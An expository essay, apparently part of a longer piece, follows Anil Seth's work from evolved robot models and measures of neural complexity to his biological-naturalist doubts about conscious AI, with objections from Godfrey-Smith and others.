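Seth thought the thesis was largely right but needed three changes. He objected most to the word "cognition". Godfrey-Smith lists perception, internal representation, memory and decision making as core cognitive capacities, but elsewhere he treats cognition as whatever makes complex behaviour possible. This conflates behaviour and mechanism, which can differ greatly in complexity, as in Simon's ant. Seth gives the example of the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who suggested that an animal that copes with a complex enough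 environment must have psychological mechanisms and not merely physiological ones. The thesis cannot support that conclusion, because the complexity of an environment does not determine what kind of mechanism an animal uses to cope with it.

A simulated agent avoids the problem because a researcher can look inside it. Randall Beer evolved an agent that moved along a line beneath falling objects, aligning with circles and avoiding diamonds. It had seven distance sensors and a small network with feedback. Telling shapes apart is arguably a cognitive ability, but Beer could explain it by how the sensor readings interacted with the network's internal state, without first deciding whether to call it cognition.

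### Regulation without equating it with cognition

Seth also thought Godfrey-Smith had made too little of Ashby's law. The law makes the thesis measurable by treating environmental complexity as the set of disturbances and cognition as the set of responses that keep the essential variables stable. Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau had already measured the variety of both in a simulated grid world with different patterns of food. In well-adapted agents, the variety of responses approached the information content of the environment. The agents also came to resemble each other, which suggests that they had settled on the right response to each situation rather than varying their responses at random.

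Ashby also pointed out that some variation helps an animal, which Godfrey-Smith's two conditions leave out. For example, a smell that gets stronger near food is a change in the environment that an animal can use to find the food.

Godfrey-Smith may have kept his distance from the law because it seems to reduce cognition to homeostasis, which means keeping some internal quantity steady by varying others. He accepted that cognition sometimes works this way. People who light a fire to keep warm, for example, use intelligence to hold their body temperature steady, which helps them survive. Someone who dodges a falling rock also survives through perception and coordination, but dodging helps directly, without keeping any internal quantity steady.

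Seth agreed about the rock and argued that the law does not say otherwise. Ashby defined essential variables as the ones whose stability is a condition of survival. At that level of abstraction, "the response kept the essential variables stable" says little more than "the response kept the animal alive", which is true of dodging a rock. Whether a particular mechanism is homeostatic in the stronger sense is a separate question, to settle case by case. This is a good defence, but it makes the law less informative, since it now covers every useful response and says nothing about what sort of mechanism produces it. (Regulation of the body has a much larger part in Seth's later theory of consciousness.)

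Researchers still disagree about how much regulation counts as cognition. In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy point out that liberal readings of Godfrey-Smith's thesis make even bacteria cognitive, and they argue that flexible regulation is not enough for cognition. Seth's version avoids this dispute by dropping the word "cognition", but no longer explains what distinguishes cognition from other responses.

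### How animals shape their own environments

The remaining change concerns *construction*, the ways an organism shapes its environment. A beaver that builds a dam physically alters the river. Organisms also affect which parts of the world matter to them, their Umwelt, without altering anything outside. An animal's size determines whether a patch of ground is evenly warm or has warm and cold spots for the animal, and its sensors determine which changes in light it can react to.

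Godfrey-Smith admitted only the beaver's kind of construction into the thesis. He worried that in the other kind, the organism passively accommodates its environment. His example is an organism that evolves a way to detoxify a poison, so that the chemical is unchanged but no longer harmful. Seth replied that the change could just as well count as a response. He also gave a case without accommodation, in which an animal is sensitive to only some kinds of bright light and moves away from them to stay cool. Its sensitivity determines which light it responds to, and moving away is still a response.

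The line between picking out a stimulus and responding to it is not always clear, so a modeller has to choose where to draw it. The thesis does not cover fixed sensors, like those on Seth's robots, but it can help to explain sensors that evolve. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had evolved the sensors of a robot that had to distinguish triangles from squares. The task looks hard to an observer, but it became trivial once the sensors had adapted to give the robot a very simple Umwelt.

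With these changes, Seth proposed that complexity in behaviour "and/or" mechanism helps an agent respond well to a variable environment. The "and/or" is reasonable given Simon's ant, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a variable environment that produced complicated behaviour and a very simple mechanism would still fit. Seth said that the link to mechanism was probably the easiest part to prove wrong, and that evidence against it would be as interesting as evidence for it.

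### Measuring the complexity of a network

By 2002 Seth had moved to the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, where he worked with its director, Gerald Edelman. In *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks*, Seth and Edelman (2004) returned to the question with a measure that the robot experiment had lacked. They evolved networks to control a simulated head and eye that had to keep looking at a target. Some networks evolved in simple conditions and others in rich ones, which differed in both the environment and the head and eye.

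The quantity is *neural complexity*, which Edelman had introduced with Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns in 1994. For a network of *n* units, it is

C = Σ ⟨I(Xₖ; rest)⟩, for k = 1 to n/2

Here I(Xₖ; rest) is the mutual information between a group of k units and all the other units, or how much knowing the activity of one reduces uncertainty about the other. The angle brackets mean the average over all groups of that size. If eight on/off units behave independently, every term is zero. If they are all copies of one unit that is on half the time, each of the four terms is 1 bit and the total is 4 bits. The total can be higher when units do different things but still influence one another, because larger groups then share more information with the rest than smaller ones do. A high score therefore reflects a balance between specialised units and coordination across the network.

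Networks from the rich conditions had higher neural complexity than those from the simple ones, and their behaviour was more flexible and robust. Seth and Edelman concluded only that complex neural dynamics can accompany adaptive behaviour in rich conditions. Neural complexity depended on the head and eye as well as on the environment.

Larger simulations have made the relation look less straightforward. Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, tracked the neural complexity of agents in a simulated ecosystem and found that evolution always guided it, but "not in a single direction". One reason more complexity is not always better may be that real brains use a lot of energy, whereas Seth's robots lost no points for having more active hidden units. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, evolved networks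 for agents that face both changing seasons and the energy demands of a larger brain.

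## From the Sussex models to doubts about conscious AI

Seth had gone to San Diego in 2001 to return to studying consciousness. In *From COGS to Consciousness*, he recalls southern California as one of the few places where scientists were studying it. He also remembers Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize for work in immunology, as one of the few advocates of a biology of consciousness. Researchers at the Neurosciences Institute built robots controlled by simulated brains, and in 2005 Seth co-edited a journal issue on such robots. He also kept working with evolved networks, now partly to learn what they might reveal about conscious brains.

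### Causal density

Edelman and Tononi had pointed out that every conscious experience is both differentiated and integrated. It differs from every other experience a person could have, yet the person has it as a single scene. Seth looked for brain activity with the same two features. He called such activity an *explanatory correlate* of consciousness because it would help explain a property of experience, not merely accompany it.

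Neural complexity was one way to measure such activity. In 2005 Seth analysed evolved networks with another measure, *causal density*, which uses a statistical notion of cause from the economist Clive Granger. One unit influences another, in this sense, if its past helps to predict the other better than the other's own past does alone. For a network of *n* units,

causal density = (number of significant influences) / n(n − 1)

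Ten units have 90 possible influences, so if 27 of them are significant the density is 0.3. Independent units score zero, and so do units that all do the same thing, because each unit's own past already contains anything the others could add. Seth (2009) reports in *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness* that causal density, like neural complexity, rises as a simple artificial agent's behaviour becomes more flexible. He concludes that complex dynamics, "and therefore perhaps consciousness", may help an animal by making its responses more flexible. The link to consciousness is tentative, because nobody supposes that these agents were conscious.

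Causal density and neural complexity can give conflicting results. Murray Shanahan simulated clusters of spiking neurons and gradually strengthened the connections between them. Causal density peaked at an intermediate strength, when the clusters influenced one another without firing in step. Neural complexity started to rise only when the clusters began to synchronise, and by then causal density was falling. Seth suggests this is probably because neural complexity compares activity at a single instant and so misses influences that take time.

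### Simulating consciousness without creating it

Seth returned to Sussex in 2006, and in 2010 he and the psychiatrist Hugo Critchley opened a centre there for the science of consciousness. He had already set out what he thought computer models could contribute in his 2009 review, where he cited Braitenberg's view that it is easier to build something simple and understand it than to take apart something complex. He added that this method doesn't require conscious systems to be computational, and that he wasn't assuming they were.

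One of Seth's examples comes from evolutionary robotics. Josh Bongard and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to let a four-legged robot work out a model of its own body that it could revise after losing a leg. Seth treats this model as an artificial version of the self-model that, according to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, gives people their first-person point of view.

In another 2009 paper, *The strength of weak artificial consciousness*, Seth distinguishes strong artificial consciousness, which means building something conscious, from weak artificial consciousness, which means simulating the mechanisms that might underlie consciousness in order to understand them. He favours the weak project, though he says the strong one is "not impossible in principle". He argues that using one model both as a conscious thing and as a tool for finding out what consciousness requires is circular,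 and that it lets researchers put off comparing the model with data from brains.

In a 2021 podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Anil Seth on Emergence, Information, and Consciousness*, Seth compares the two projects to the strong and weak versions of artificial life and AI. He says people are usually attracted to the strong version first but make more progress with the weak one. This is advice about method, and someone who thinks computers could be conscious can follow it too.

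### Seth's case for biological naturalism

Seth's doubts have since grown firmer. In 2021 he told Quanta Magazine, in *Anil Seth Finds Consciousness in Life's Push Against Entropy*, that he knew of no fully convincing reason to think consciousness does or doesn't depend on what a system is made of, though he leaned towards thinking it does. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025), he argues for that view at length. He thinks that probably only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. An artificial system might therefore have to be alive in some relevant sense to be conscious, but it would not have to be made of carbon. He adds that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

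Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. David Chalmers and others have developed a well-known argument for a similar view, based on a thought experiment in which silicon parts replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each part responds exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. They argue that it would be odd if experience faded while behaviour stayed the same, so silicon should be able to support experience.

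Seth denies that anyone could make exact silicon replacements for neurons. Some neurons seem to fire partly to stop harmful by-products of metabolism from building up, so an exact replacement would need a metabolism too. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, and a silicon brain would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Evolution had no reason to separate what a brain does from what it is made of, as engineers do when they separate a computer's software from its hardware.

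These examples show that exact replacement is much harder than the thought experiment suggests. But they don't establish that clearing by-products has anything to do with experience, and a functionalist can reply that a copy needs only the functions that matter to the mind. Seth, following the philosopher Rosa Cao, doubts that those functions can be separated from the rest. He accepts that such arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it.

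Seth also argues that simulating something usually doesn't produce it. For example, nothing gets wet inside a computer forecasting rain. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth agrees about calculators, because adding is a computation. The open question is whether consciousness is more like addition or rain, which neither example can settle.

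### Fluent output and its observers

The 2025 article cites none of Seth's own papers from before 2009, so any link between his early models and his present view has to come from his other writing or from comparing the arguments. One possible link is the lesson of Simon's ant, that a simple mechanism can produce complicated behaviour. If that is right, a chatbot's fluent conversation is weak evidence that anything like a human mind produces it.

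Seth writes that language models can mimic aspects of language even if the processes inside them are a poor caricature of those in people. In his prize-winning essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he compares them with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. AlphaFold is rather similar inside, but as far as Seth knows, nobody has called it conscious. People respond to the output, and proteins don't move them as conversation does. Seth also wrote *Richard Dawkins' chatbot isn't conscious – it's just all talk*, a reply to the biologist about the chatbot Claude.

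The essay also criticises saying that language models "hallucinate" when they produce falsehoods. Hallucinations are experiences, so the word suggests that the model has experiences, and Seth prefers "confabulate". This resembles his early warning that an observer's label for a behaviour, such as "parenting" for Lorenz's duck, may not describe anything inside the animal.

But Seth doesn't mention the duck or his thesis here. He attributes the mistake to psychological biases, such as the tendency to assume that intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in people. The 2025 article also mentions an ant, citing Simon, but Seth uses it as an example of intelligent behaviour. The link with the early work is therefore a reader's inference, though a natural one.

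Distrust of behaviour also does little to support biological naturalism. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assume computational functionalism, but they too don't rely on what AI systems say, and instead examine the systems' architecture for features that theories of consciousness describe. Distrust of behaviour is a reason to examine the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism has to be alive.

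### From batteries to living bodies

The animat had to keep two batteries charged, and Seth later used Ashby's essential variables to describe what any such agent has to do. In his present theory, the fundamental purpose of brains is to keep the body within limits. In *Anil Seth on the predictive brain and how to study consciousness*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), he points out that he has no experience of the shape or position of his spleen. The brain needs information about how well it is regulating the body rather than about the spleen's shape or position, and Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad.

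The theory behind this is *predictive processing*, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and reduces errors by changing the prediction or by acting. If the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 °C and its sensory signals correspond to 36 °C, lowering the prediction would remove the error, but shivering also removes it and keeps the person alive. A prediction that stays fixed in this way works like a thermostat setting.

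Seth connects this with the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. An organism survives only in a small range of states, so it has to avoid signals that would be very improbable for a creature of its kind. The improbability of a signal *s* is its surprisal, −log p(s). With logarithms to base 2, a signal with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10. An organism can't measure this directly, but it can reduce another quantity, *F*, the free energy, for which

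F ≥ −log p(s)

Reducing *F* therefore limits surprisal. Under some mathematical assumptions, it amounts to reducing prediction error. Seth thinks this connects perception with how a single cell maintains itself.

Seth traces the idea that regulation needs prediction to cybernetics, and cites a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. He therefore connects Ashby's work to his own theory of consciousness, but not through his early models. The 1970 paper also makes a different claim from the law of requisite variety, which concerns the range of an agent's responses.

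The animat regulated its batteries but was a computer program, so regulation isn't enough to connect it to biological naturalism either. Seth allows that a physical robot which had to maintain its energy and structure could have a real, non-biological form of homeostasis. But it would lack *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living cell continually remakes the material it consists of, an idea introduced by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Nothing in the animat corresponds to autopoiesis, because its wheels and sensors did not wear out or need rebuilding.

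Kleiner raises a related objection in *Defining Biological Naturalism*. He considers Seth's view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. The animat supports his argument at least for regulation, which it achieved without being alive.

### The body, the environment and computation

Seth's clearest statement about the influence of Sussex concerns computation. In his 2011 recollections, he praises dynamical systems theory, which he learned there, for connecting the nervous system with behaviour through the interaction of brain, body and environment. He writes that it does this without "intermediate (and perhaps illusory) levels of description", such as computation, information processing and representation.

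In the 2025 article, Seth presents the same theory as an alternative to the idea that the brain is a computer, citing the philosopher Tim van Gelder rather than Harvey or Husbands. The 2011 essay doesn't discuss conscious machines, but it shows that he associated Sussex with doubts about computation well before the current debate over chatbots.

However, an emphasis on the body doesn't by itself count against conscious AI. Seth notes that if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body in a virtual environment should be enough too. The animat had both. He also allows that consciousness might be biological without needing a body or an environment, and suggests lab-grown clumps of brain tissue as a test case.

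A footnote in the 2025 article gives a more telling example from evolutionary computing at Sussex. Adrian Thompson used genetic algorithms to evolve circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some circuits relied on their components' position relative to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. A designer would have ignored these physical details, but the genetic algorithms kept whatever improved a circuit's score.

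Seth includes the chips to show how a function can become tied to the material that performs it, as he thinks has happened in brains. This is the closest he comes to using artificial evolution as an argument about conscious AI. The chips were silicon, so they support the claim that material can matter but not the further claim that it must be alive.

Seth's networks that evolved in simulation under heavy noise worked without adjustment on real Khepera robots. This result seems to conflict with his doubts about conscious AI, but he could consistently accept both because he distinguishes intelligence, which is about what a system does, from consciousness, which is about what it is like to be that system. On his view, a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as the real thing. His early models were all about behaviour, so their success in simulation is not evidence against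 either view of consciousness.

### The return of internal models

Predictive processing fits awkwardly with what Seth learned at Sussex. Harvey wanted researchers to stop assuming that brains represent things, and the animat needed only links from its sensors to its wheels. In Seth's current theory, the brain contains a hierarchy of models that make predictions about the body and the world. The cricket fielder in his 2002 paper fits the older view better, because it reached the ball without predicting where it would land.

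Prediction and error correction also look like computation. Seth replies that in living things they are a continuous physical process, and that the algorithms are "pale shadows" of it. That would keep his theory consistent with his doubts about conscious computers, but it depends on the free energy principle, and he admits that researchers still dispute the principle's larger claims. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argues that anyone who accepts the principle should think conscious language models more likely. Training does teach language models to reduce prediction errors. Seth would say that a language model's errors don't affect whether it continues to exist, while an organism's do.

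In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025), whose environmental complexity thesis Seth had criticised in 2002, welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but thinks, on biological grounds, that its emphasis on predictive processing is probably a wrong turn. His example is the male funnel-web spider, which spends almost all its life in a den ambushing prey. To mate, it has to go out and face many uncertainties, even though staying in for another day will always mean fewer surprises.

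Seth had answered a similar objection in his 2021 book *Being You* by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith responds that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same. He also cites corals, which release eggs and sperm into the sea all at once. A coral can time this well or badly, but it never receives any signal indicating which. He concludes that perception and prediction serve action, not the reverse.

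This strong objection also bears on the earlier exchange. Ashby's essential variables concern survival, so they account for dodging a falling rock but not for the spider leaving home, where it is safer. The animat could not face this conflict between survival and reproduction because it was set up so that keeping its batteries full and leaving descendants were the same thing. Godfrey-Smith's view that action needn't serve prediction fits the animat better than Seth's present theory does.

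The objection weakens Seth's doubts about AI much less, because Godfrey-Smith shares the view that consciousness is biological. Seth also has sources for that view outside Sussex robotics, including Edelman, as well as Godfrey-Smith's work on metabolism. His interest in consciousness is older still. When Bright asked in *On 'Being You'* how it began, Seth mentioned questions he had wondered about as a child, such as what happens after death.

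### Evolving networks that predict

Seth still uses artificial evolution in his research. *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (Tolle, Luppi and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, uses it to study prediction. The journal *Patterns* published the paper in 2026. A reservoir computer is a network with fixed internal connections, and training changes only the weights that turn the network's activity into an output. In this study, the connections followed a map of the links between 100 regions of the human cortex. The networks had to forecast chaotic systems, including a set of equations from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz.

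The researchers wanted to know whether good forecasts depend on activity that belongs to the network as a whole. They measured this with

ψ = I(yₜ; yₜ₊₁) − Σ I(xᵢ; yₜ₊₁)

The first term is how much information the forecast at one moment carries about the next forecast. The second adds up how much information each neuron separately carries about that next forecast. A positive ψ means that the whole carries information that no single neuron does. A negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts information several times when many neurons share it.

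The researchers evolved the general settings of networks in ten populations of 100 over 3,000 generations. When they selected for accurate forecasts, ψ rose as the errors fell. When they selected for ψ instead, the forecasts improved. In a separate test of 4,000 networks with random settings, forecasts with a positive ψ had a median success rate above 80 per cent in every environment.

The method is close to that of Seth's thesis, since the researchers choose what to reward and then look at what mechanism evolves. But they reward prediction, and the animat never had to predict anything. They also describe biological neural networks as performing "complex computations", although Seth later wrote in his prize-winning essay that brains are not computers. He could reconcile the two by saying that computation is a useful description of a brain without being what the brain literally does.
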